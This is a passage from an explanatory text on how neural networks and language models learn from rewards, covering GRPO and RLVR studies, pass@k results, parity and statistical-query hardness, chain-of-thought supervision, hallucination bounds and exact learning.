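| What the network learns from | Probability of A afterwards |
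|---|---|
| A labelled example | 0.475 |
| A right attempt | 0.414 |
| A wrong attempt | 0.265 |

Only one attempt in four is right, so A's score rises by 0.19 on average, a quarter of the 0.75 that a label would add. For any number of answers, if only one is right and the network gives it probability p, the average policy-gradient step is p times the step from a labelled example. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the average step is a thousandth of the step from a label.

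The baseline does not alter this average, because its effects on different attempts cancel out. Without it, a wrong attempt would change nothing, because its reward is zero. With 1,000 answers and a baseline of 0.001, a wrong attempt lowers the score of the answer tried by about 0.001 and raises the score of each other answer by a millionth. If the answers share nothing that a network could generalise from, each error rules out little more than itself.

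### When rewards are too rare

Suppose a lock requires ten choices in a row, with ten options each time, and opens only if all ten are right. Only one of the 10^10 possible sequences earns a reward. A learner that picks at random needs ten billion attempts on average, which would take nearly four months at a thousand attempts per second. With twenty choices, it would take about three billion years.

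A policy-gradient learner does no better, because every reward is zero until the first success, so the update is zero too. It can also repeat sequences it has already tried, which a systematic search would avoid.

Three things can prevent this explosion.

**Partial rewards.** Suppose the lock clicks whenever another choice in the sequence is right. The learner can then find the choices one at a time, with at most nine errors on each, so it opens the lock after at most 90 wrong attempts.

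**Generalisation across states.** Suppose the options come in ten different colours and the right one is always the same colour. A learner that tries one colour throughout each attempt needs at most ten attempts. If the same colour is also right for other locks, the learner can open those on the first try.

A network that starts with a good policy needs fewer attempts to produce a correct sequence. If earlier training has given the right choice a probability of 0.5 at each of ten steps, the whole sequence is right once in 1,024 attempts on average. At 0.9 per step, about 35% of attempts succeed.

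Language models usually have a good starting policy because they learn from a lot of human text before they receive any rewards. Game-playing programs can start with almost no knowledge, but they need some other help.

### Learning Go through self-play

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, started from random weights and used no human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2017 that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

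A game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, so these games contained about a billion positions. Before each move, the program also ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which brings the total to at most about 1.6 trillion positions. That is about one in 10^158 of Go's roughly 10^170 legal positions.

Self-play avoids the problem of the lock because every game has a winner. Both sides use the same network, so they are about equally strong and improve together. The program therefore wins and loses often from the start, when both sides play badly.

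The search also gave the network something close to labels. AlphaGo Zero's simulations produced new probabilities for the possible moves, usually better than the ones the network had proposed. Training moved the network towards these probabilities and taught it to predict the winner from each position. One position therefore corrected the probabilities of all the legal moves, including those the program did not play.

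The network used the same weights in every position, so what it learned from one could carry over to others. It played very well but not correctly in every position, since researchers later found ways to beat similar Go programs.

### Groups of attempts

Developers of language models call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or runs tests on computer code, and usually gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The whole solution gets a single reward, even if it is thousands of words long.

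A widely used method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and their average reward serves as the baseline. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the advantage, which takes the place of r − b:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

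where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all 16 succeed, but then the model has little left to learn.

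If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G. When p is 0.001 and G is 16, this is 1.6%. The model would need 63 groups on average, or about a thousand attempts, to see one success. Grouping improves the use of successes, but finding one takes about as many attempts as it would without grouping.

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) compares rewards with labelled solutions on invented cases in which a model had to diagnose why a training run had failed. Training on 1,200 model solutions gave a score of 0.785 on the hard cases. Fifteen GRPO updates without those solutions raised the score only from 0.311 to 0.314.

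Fifteen updates are too few to show that GRPO could never have learned the task. Sagtani and Garg also ran 60 updates on the model that had already learned from the solutions. Its score rose by 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of case, which is too little to distinguish from chance, and by 0.33 points on less familiar kinds. The model mostly repeated the same remaining errors in every attempt, so GRPO probably had few differences to learn from.

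### Training on a single problem

Some models improve a great deal after training on one problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights attempt the same mathematics problem repeatedly. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as after training on about 1,200 problems. The score kept rising even after the model was solving the training problem almost every time.

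One problem cannot teach a model most of school mathematics. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability was already "buried in the base model", the model before this training. Their controls support this. They estimate that only 8.6 points of the gain came from anything other than learning the expected answer format. When they gave no reward for right answers and only encouraged varied output, the score still rose by 27.4 points.

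Later work in 2025 raised doubts about how far such results apply to other models. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a larger Qwen model at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers and 26.0 with training on one problem. Random rewards often did not improve models from other families. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to Qwen models' existing practice of writing computer code as they reason, which became more frequent during training.

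Mingqi Wu and colleagues found another possible cause. When they showed a Qwen model the first part of a MATH-500 problem, it often completed the text word for word, so its earlier training data probably included the test. Large gains by Qwen models on MATH-500 are therefore poor evidence that the models learned new mathematics from rewards.

### Learning only from wrong attempts

A model can improve from wrong attempts alone, even though a wrong attempt gives little information about which answer is right. Xinyu Zhu and colleagues showed this in 2025. They split the usual update into a part that makes right attempts more likely and a part that makes wrong attempts less likely, then trained some models with only the second part.

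Zhu and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Models that learned only from wrong attempts beat the original model at every k tested, up to 256, and often matched models trained with GRPO. Models that learned only from right attempts improved at k = 1 but got worse at larger k, because their answers became less varied.

The explanation is that when a wrong answer loses probability, most of it goes to the alternatives that were already more probable. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first is wrong. After one attempt that produces the first answer, with a baseline of 0.25, that answer's probability falls to about 0.676. The second answer's probability rises by 0.019, and the other two rise by only 0.003 each.

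Penalising wrong answers helps mainly when the model already has a right answer among its likely alternatives. If the right answer is among the least likely, the model gains very little. Penalising an answer that is already unlikely can also backfire, because it tends to make the most likely answer even more likely, which is called the squeezing effect. Zhu and colleagues mostly avoided this by penalising answers that the model had just produced, which tend to be likely.

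### New abilities or more reliable ones

All of this suggests that rewards may only make a model better at using abilities it already has, which researchers call sharpening. To test this, they compare models before and after training, allowing many attempts at each problem (a large k).

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and, by the same formula as for a group of attempts, its pass@64 is 99.9%. Training then raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises to 45% because the model succeeds more often on average, but pass@64 falls to 50% because the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

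Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Six training algorithms gave similar results. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

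A possible flaw in such tests is that a model with many attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it seldom solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although they checked this on only two problems.

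They conclude that the trained model's abilities are bounded by those of the base model. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did not have this limit and raised performance at every k. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also reports that reward training changed how likely different outputs were, but not the models' internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Whether a model is "already able" to solve a problem is a matter of degree. Softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so any model would produce any solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the base models succeeding within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

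### How solid the reversal is

Many published reversals have weaker statistical support than their curves suggest. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine publicly available models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Several curves visibly crossed, but only one model passed a statistical test for a real reversal, and it passed narrowly. After correcting for multiple tests, none passed.

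Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparisons. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, and its trained version in 12.2%. Unfinished answers counted as wrong, so the same pair of models could show a reversal under one limit but not under another.

Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems that were new to them. Two models with 1.5 billion weights showed a small reversal, gaining 7.6 and 11.4 percentage points at k = 1 but losing about 2 points at k = 128. The other two, with 7 billion weights, showed no reliable loss, so the reversal does not always occur.

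The losses came from very few problems. Each of the smaller models went from occasionally solving 33 of the 1,060 problems to solving none of them in 128 attempts each. Excluding these problems removed the reversal. Training can affect equally hard problems very differently. The base model solved each of two problems from the same competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model succeeded in 105 attempts on one and in none on the other.

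On the lost problems, the trained models tended to repeat one wrong answer. Yang gave one model the beginning of a correct solution to nine of these problems. It still never succeeded with the first 128 tokens, and only 17.2% of the time with the first 4,096.

Yang also trained several copies of one small model, so that the training method was the main difference between them. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), one GRPO version gained about 23 points, and a version trained on 1,405 written solutions gained about 12. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer of 3,000 problems than the base model, while the version trained on written solutions solved 24 more. These GRPO deficits are small enough to be chance, but the advantage of written solutions is not.

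### Why training can lose solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the losses to groups in which every attempt fails. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, then with 8 attempts per group, 92.3% of groups contain no success and so do not reinforce the rare solution. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the weights that the solution depends on, so the model may lose the solution before producing it often enough for training to reinforce it.

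To test this, Zhou trained a model with 7 billion weights on difficult mathematics problems, using about two million attempts per run. A second version had extra protection for problems that the base model failed in all 8 attempts. Training on those problems only kept the model close to its original behaviour.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
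| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary GRPO lost only 0.8 points at 256 attempts, though all three runs ended below the base model. The protected version was better at every number of attempts. This fits Zhou's explanation, since protecting rare solutions preserved them. In a single run, stopping GRPO after 300 of its 1,000 updates also helped. That model scored 70.2% at 256 attempts and lost nothing at one attempt. Zhou does not claim that protection teaches the model new kinds of solution.

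Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that some loss is unavoidable. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model uses one fixed set of strategies for all problems. Training multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(τf), where f is the share of problems that the strategy solves and τ measures the amount of training, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

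Suppose one strategy solves 90% of problems, another solves the remaining 10%, and the model starts by choosing each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. With τ = 5, the model uses the first strategy 98.2% of the time, which raises pass@1 to 88.6% but lowers pass@10 to 91.7%.

Liu proves that if every strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model. Probability given to one strategy has to come from another. This happens because the problems share strategies. With a separate policy for each problem, exact training of this kind would never make any problem harder.

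The theorem depends on its assumptions about which strategies are available. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without any loss. Even when some problems become harder, pass@k need not fall below the base model's if the hardest problems have another good strategy. Liu trained no language models. In Yang's test, the two larger models did not show a reliable reversal. Because the theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies, it also cannot show whether training could create a new one.

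### Tasks with no initial success

Sharpening alone cannot explain how a model learns a task it almost never succeeds at. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during ordinary reward training. As training went on, the model stopped solving other problems it had once solved, and these losses increasingly offset the gain. Comparing only the total number of problems solved before and after training can therefore hide new successes.

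Outside help makes such gains larger. Cai and colleagues found problems that were at or just beyond a model's limit and had a stronger model write solutions to 20 of them. They trained the weaker model on these solutions and then used GRPO. They ran the whole procedure three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Because the written solutions are labelled examples, the result does not show that rewards alone can add abilities, but it does show that a few labels can make rewards useful on problems where every attempt used to fail.

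The help can also be temporary. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs in Q, a rare language used in finance. At first, half the training questions came with two solved examples in the prompt, but this share fell steadily to zero.

Before reward training, the model solved none of the test problems, and showing it examples raised this to 0.4%. Ordinary GRPO with partial rewards for passing some of the tests reached 5.0%. GRPO with the temporary examples reached 26.3%, although the test problems came without examples.

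*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for learning from rewards without any initial success. It uses Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in that language.

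In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept tapes that contained a certain pattern of colours. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The model did not improve when trained using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, as expected when every attempt fails.

Sun and colleagues then changed the reward in two stages:

1. For about 100 updates, the model received partial credit for the share of test cases that its factory handled correctly. It improved at first and then stopped, still solving almost no puzzles completely.
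2. They returned to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 updates, the model solved fewer than 1% of puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it ended up solving nearly all of them, including the test puzzles.

Each update used 768 attempts, so the model made about 350,000 attempts during the long wait. That is a lot of trial and error for a family with 742 training puzzles. But the model did not have to make every possible error, and the skill carried over to puzzles it had never attempted.

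The original success rate may not have been exactly zero. 12,800 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the average rate was below about 0.023%. A supporter of the sharpening view could reply that the base model would have found a solution with far more attempts, but this makes the claim much weaker, because nobody would use that many attempts in practice. A rise from no success in 128 attempts to nearly 100% is a new ability for most purposes.

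As an alternative to partial credit, Sun and colleagues also tried training the model on easier puzzles first. This worked only when the easier puzzles shared some structure with the harder ones. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the target family, but equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

Partial credit does not always lead to a full solution. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model learned to pass a few more test cases and then stopped improving, without solving a whole puzzle. In other experiments, with programs that simulate bouncing balls, reward training let a model combine skills it had practised separately, and it solved 60–70% of the problems for some new combinations. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

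## Problems where learning comes close to exhaustive search

A language model learned to solve Manufactoria puzzles after receiving partial credit for factories that passed some of the tests. Other problems allow no partial credit, even when every example comes with the right answer. The standard example is parity. For networks trained on it by gradient descent, the argument that a learner must try nearly everything is almost correct.

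### A rule with no near misses

Suppose an office accepts a form if an odd number of certain boxes are ticked, and ignores the rest. The learner sees randomly completed forms with the office's answers, but doesn't know which boxes count. There are 19,600 possible sets of boxes if 3 of 50 count, and about 10.3 billion if 10 count.

A nearly right guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. Suppose boxes 1, 2 and 3 count, and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. The guess gives the right answer only when boxes 3 and 4 are both ticked or both empty, which happens on half of all forms. Any wrong set of boxes gives the right answer on exactly half of all forms, however many of its boxes are correct.

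The examples still contain enough information. The halving algorithm would find ten hidden boxes after at most 33 mistakes, although it would have to check billions of sets for each form. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, is much faster. It treats each form as an equation about which boxes count. Suppose a form has three boxes and the office gives these answers:

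- ticks in boxes 1 and 2: accepted
- ticks in boxes 2 and 3: accepted
- ticks in all three boxes: rejected.

Adding a tick in box 3 to the form with ticks in boxes 1 and 2 changed the answer, so box 3 counts. The office accepted the form with ticks in boxes 2 and 3, so box 2 doesn't count, and box 1 must. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that this method needs only about n examples and n³ steps for n boxes. For 50 boxes, that is about 50 forms and 125,000 steps. The examples therefore contain enough information to identify the boxes that count, and the difficulty lies in searching for them by gradient.

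### Why the gradient carries so little signal

A gradient is an average over examples. The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, describes learners that have access only to averages, not to individual examples. Such a learner queries the average of a quantity between −1 and 1 and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ.

An informal argument shows why this learner needs so many queries:

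1. The squares of a quantity's correlations with all the different parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with it.
2. If the true parity is not among them, the answer can be the same as if the office had tossed a coin for each form. The query then rules out at most 1/τ² candidate sets.
3. The learner therefore needs about τ² queries for every candidate set.

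With τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 sets, so finding ten hidden boxes among 50 takes about a million queries. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 examples. A learner that drew fresh examples for every query would use about ten billion, or about one for each candidate set.

Gaussian elimination is not subject to this limit because it works with individual examples. Gradient descent does not fit the model exactly either. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof allows an adversary to choose the errors in the answers, whereas the errors in SGD come from random sampling. Researchers have designed a contrived network in which SGD carries out Gaussian elimination. The model also can't explain why ordinary networks struggle when all n boxes count, since there is then only one candidate set.

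### Progress beneath a flat loss

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary networks come to this limit. They trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of k bits hidden among n input bits, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every problem within 100,000 updates in at least a fifth of the attempts. On these small problems, the number of updates needed grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to the statistical-query limit and far better than a blind search through the weights, which would take time exponential in n. The number of updates grew more steeply on larger problems.

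Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of the training, then rose suddenly to 100%. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think the network did not find the right set by luck, although the sudden rise makes it look that way.

- In a million training runs, none succeeded near the start. With random guessing, success would be most likely on the first attempt and slightly less likely on each later one.
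- The time a network took depended mainly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it happened to see.
- Making the network much wider did not speed up training in proportion, as it would if each unit were making separate guesses.

The weights on the hidden bits grew steadily while the loss stayed flat, because their gradients differ very slightly from those of the other weights. The gradient for an input's weight depends on how a unit's on-off state correlates with the parity of a set of bits. This set is the hidden set with that input removed if it belongs there, or added if it doesn't, so it has either k − 1 or k + 1 bits. A unit's state correlates slightly more with the parity of the smaller set.

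By the formula Barak and colleagues use, with 51 inputs and starting weights of +1 or −1, the correlations have these sizes:

| Hidden bits | For an input in the hidden set | For any other input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.0023 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.0000026 | 0.0000006 |

Halving such a difference quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it. Detection takes several hundred thousand examples with four hidden bits and hundreds of billions with ten, which is more than the number of candidate sets. With ten bits, gradient descent still makes progress at every step, but it is no faster than trying the sets one by one.

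### Staircases and leaps

Parity becomes much easier if the output also reveals something about smaller sets. To write this as a formula, let an input be −1 if its box has a tick and 1 if it is empty. The parity of four boxes is then the product z₁z₂z₃z₄, which is −1 for an odd number of ticks and 1 for an even number. Compare it with a sum that contains the same product:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

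The sum correlates with z₁, so a network can find that input first. It then has to find only one new input to learn z₁z₂, and one more for each later term. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) named this structure and proved that a form of gradient-based training can learn such functions in time that grows polynomially with the number of inputs.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised the idea with a measure called leap complexity. A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces when the terms are listed in the order that makes this number as small as possible. The sum above has a leap of 1, while the product of four inputs on its own has a leap of 4.

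They conjecture that, for a function that depends on a fixed number of its d inputs, SGD needs about

d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1.

With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the sum takes about 100 steps to learn and the bare product about a million. The product of eight inputs would take about 10^14 steps, but adding a single intermediate term to the output, the product of the first four inputs, would cut this to about a million.

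In one experiment, they trained a network on a sum whose terms added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs in turn. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before each new group of inputs. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks, under particular assumptions about the inputs and the training method. The step count also assumes that SGD uses each example only once. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that taking two steps on the same examples can make some functions much faster to learn.

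Decision trees, which choose one input at a time to split the data, also depend on staircases. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) finds that these trees, like neural networks, need few examples to learn functions with a staircase and exponentially many to learn functions without one.

### Writing out the steps

Another way to provide intermediate results is to train a network to write them down. The parity of eight bits can be computed in seven steps, each taking the parity of two bits: four pairs of inputs, two pairs of their results, and one final pair. If the eight bits are hidden among 50, there are 536,878,650 possible sets of eight. But if the training data include the result of every step, the network only has to find one pair at a time. There are at most 1,540 possible pairs at each step, and fewer than 11,000 over all seven.

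*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proved that a simple one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate results. Without them, any method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients fails to learn the parity within a polynomial number of steps. This negative result again assumes that an adversary can choose the inaccuracies. An earlier paper, *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), proved a similar contrast for a different kind of network.

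Most of the examples need not include the written steps. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of all 50 input bits. A quarter of the training sequences gave the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After about ten million sequences, the model's accuracy was still about 50% when it always chose the most likely next symbol. Training with rewards for correct final answers then raised this accuracy to 100% after relatively few further examples.

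The model had already learned from the long sequences how to compute parity, but it usually imitated the short ones and guessed. Long answers were right every time and short ones half the time. If training keeps only the right answers, the odds of a long answer double in each round, and the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40% and then to 57%. The rewards made the model more likely to use a procedure it had learned from the training data.

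*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that transformers trained with written steps answered every parity question correctly, at lengths from 8 to 256 bits, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers erased the steps before the answer. Models that wrote no steps still solved parity in 15 of 18 runs when they were trained on more targets than the final answer alone. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a training schedule that gradually replaces the written steps with blanks, so that the model learns to do the computation internally.

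### Noise and secret keys

Gaussian elimination needs every label to be correct, because one wrong equation can spoil the whole solution. SGD tolerates wrong labels better. Barak and colleagues trained a network on the parity of 3 bits among 50 with 49% of the labels flipped at random, and it still found the rule. Flipping that many labels leaves only a fiftieth of the original correlation, so detecting it takes about 2,500 times as many examples. This is also evidence that ordinary networks do not solve parity by Gaussian elimination.

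No fast method of any kind is known when the labels are noisy and there are many hidden bits. If the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, the best known algorithm takes time 2 raised to a power of order d/log d, according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026). Several cryptographic schemes rely on the difficulty of this problem.

Ciphers are the extreme case because their designers remove the clues that a learner could use. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. In a well-designed cipher, a key with 127 correct bits produces output no closer to the right message than a random key does. In principle, a few messages and their encrypted versions usually determine the key, but nobody should expect gradient descent to find it. Such ciphers are considered secure because known attacks fail, though nobody has proved that a fast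 attack is impossible.

### Facts with no pattern

Birthdays, by contrast, are hard to learn because they follow no pattern, like labels decided by coin tosses. A learner can only guess a new person's birthday, however much computation it can use.

Even on these problems, a learner doesn't have to make every possible error. A network with enough capacity can learn 1,000 birthdays from 1,000 labels, while a learner told only whether each guess is right might make up to 364 errors for each person.

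In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument concerns the base model, before any further training. It compares producing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a classifier accepts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. The test for this classifier consists half of true statements from the training source and half of random falsehoods. Then

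share of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. Calibration here means that the model gives its high-probability statements the same total probability as they have in the training source.

If the classifier accepts many falsehoods, the model must assign them a lot of probability. If it rejects many truths, the model assigns each of those truths very little probability, and a calibrated model must then have put the missing probability on falsehoods. For birthdays that never appeared in training, no classifier can reliably tell the true date from the others, so a calibrated model must produce errors.

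The size of the effect depends on how often the model faces facts it has never seen. A method due to Turing estimates this from the facts seen exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements in a sample concern people mentioned only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next statement will concern someone new. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

share of false answers ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

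where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that concern a fact seen once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed error rate is about 7.7% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes that facts are random and independent, that there is one way to state each, and that the training data contain no errors. Real data contain errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to make matters worse. The independence assumption matters more, because many facts follow patterns. A person's surname, for example, is some evidence about their parents' surnames.

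Falsehoods about well-known subjects also need another explanation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved an earlier version of the theorem, notes that the titles of books and articles tend to appear many times in training data. Models therefore have no statistical need to invent titles, although they often have.

*Innovation* (2026) examines the earlier theorem and separates the claim that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods from the claim that it must produce them at a particular rate. One version of the bound on the rate becomes vacuous when the training data are too large compared with the number of possible unseen statements. Avoiding this requires a further assumption about how probable the unseen statements are.

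Calibration is the assumption developers can most easily change. Standard training encourages it, because a model whose probabilities are too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them. But a model that always says "I don't know" never says anything false, even though it predicts text badly. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says that it doesn't know. They therefore reject the claim that every language model must make false statements.

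"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing confidently partly because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a random birthday guess loses almost 9 points on average.

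This part of the argument is less firmly established than the theorem. It shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from those tests. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea is not new, and Kalai and colleagues say that others had already noticed the problem with such scoring.

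Abstaining also has a drawback if a model can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 50 questions to test how older models respond to instructions to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no unsupported answers, but they also declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered from the information supplied.

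## Errors that remain after training

Language models get birthdays wrong because birthdays follow no pattern. Errors can also remain on tasks with a clear rule, even when a network passes ordinary tests. Those tests measure average accuracy, and a network with nearly perfect average accuracy can still fail every time on particular inputs.

### Average and exact correctness

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems meant to reason should aim to be right on every input, a goal called exact learning. The usual goal is a small average loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and all inputs are equally common. A network that fails on one input in a trillion then has an average loss of one trillionth, but its loss on the worst input is 1, the same as for a network that is always wrong.

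Exact learning can take far more examples. Suppose a form has 20 tick boxes, and an office either rejects every form or accepts only the blank one. A learner that always answers "reject" is right on at least 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 possible forms, but it can't tell which rule the office follows until its examples include the blank form. If forms arrive at random, it needs about 727,000 examples for an even chance of that. With 100 boxes, it needs about 9 × 10^29. György and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this growth.

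In this example, a learner has to see a large share of all cases, but it doesn't have to make many errors. If it always answers "reject", its only possible mistake is on the blank form.

The same difficulty arises when "yes" and "no" answers are about equally common. For example, the rules "the first number is at least as large as the second" and "the first number is larger than the second" disagree only when the two numbers are equal. For random 50-bit numbers, that happens about once in 10^15 examples.

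György and colleagues show that many networks face this problem even if developers care about only one of the two rules. Before training, an ordinary network with no built-in preference treats "yes" and "no" alike, and its input positions alike. Swapping the two numbers and reversing every answer turns the rule "at least as large" into the rule "larger". Such a network therefore favours neither rule until it is trained on a pair of equal numbers.

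These results assume that examples arrive at random. A teacher who knows the rule could include some equal pairs. For rules that a one-layer network can represent, György and colleagues prove that 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, where d is the number of inputs, are enough for a learner that picks the maximum-margin boundary. With 100 inputs, that is 202 examples. But the right examples depend on the learner as well as the rule, and finding them for a powerful network may not be feasible.

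Writing out intermediate steps also reduces errors. György and colleagues trained a transformer on small logic puzzles with worked solutions, then tested it on puzzles generated in a different way. It still got 0.1% of them wrong, though far fewer than without the worked solutions.

The statistical reply is that a case too rare to appear in training is also too rare to matter much in use. This holds if the cases in use come from the same source as the training data, and the resulting guarantees don't depend on the number of possible inputs. Exactness is also hard to confirm, since testing a network on every pair of 50-bit numbers would take 2^100 tests. György and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and more training data may eventually remove the mistakes that matter in practice.

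They answer that nobody knows in advance what people will ask a general-purpose system, so there is no fixed source of cases to average over. They also cite many reasoning failures by language models from 2025 or earlier, which are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The mathematical results don't depend on these failures.

The appropriate standard depends on the task. György and colleagues accept that exact learning makes no sense for recognising photographs, where only the examples define the right answer. In formal mathematics, a separate program can check every step of a proof. A network's errors may then slow the search for a proof, but they can't make the system accept a false one. The remaining risk is that an ordinary question is mistranslated into formal language, so the system correctly proves the wrong statement.

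### Inputs designed to cause errors

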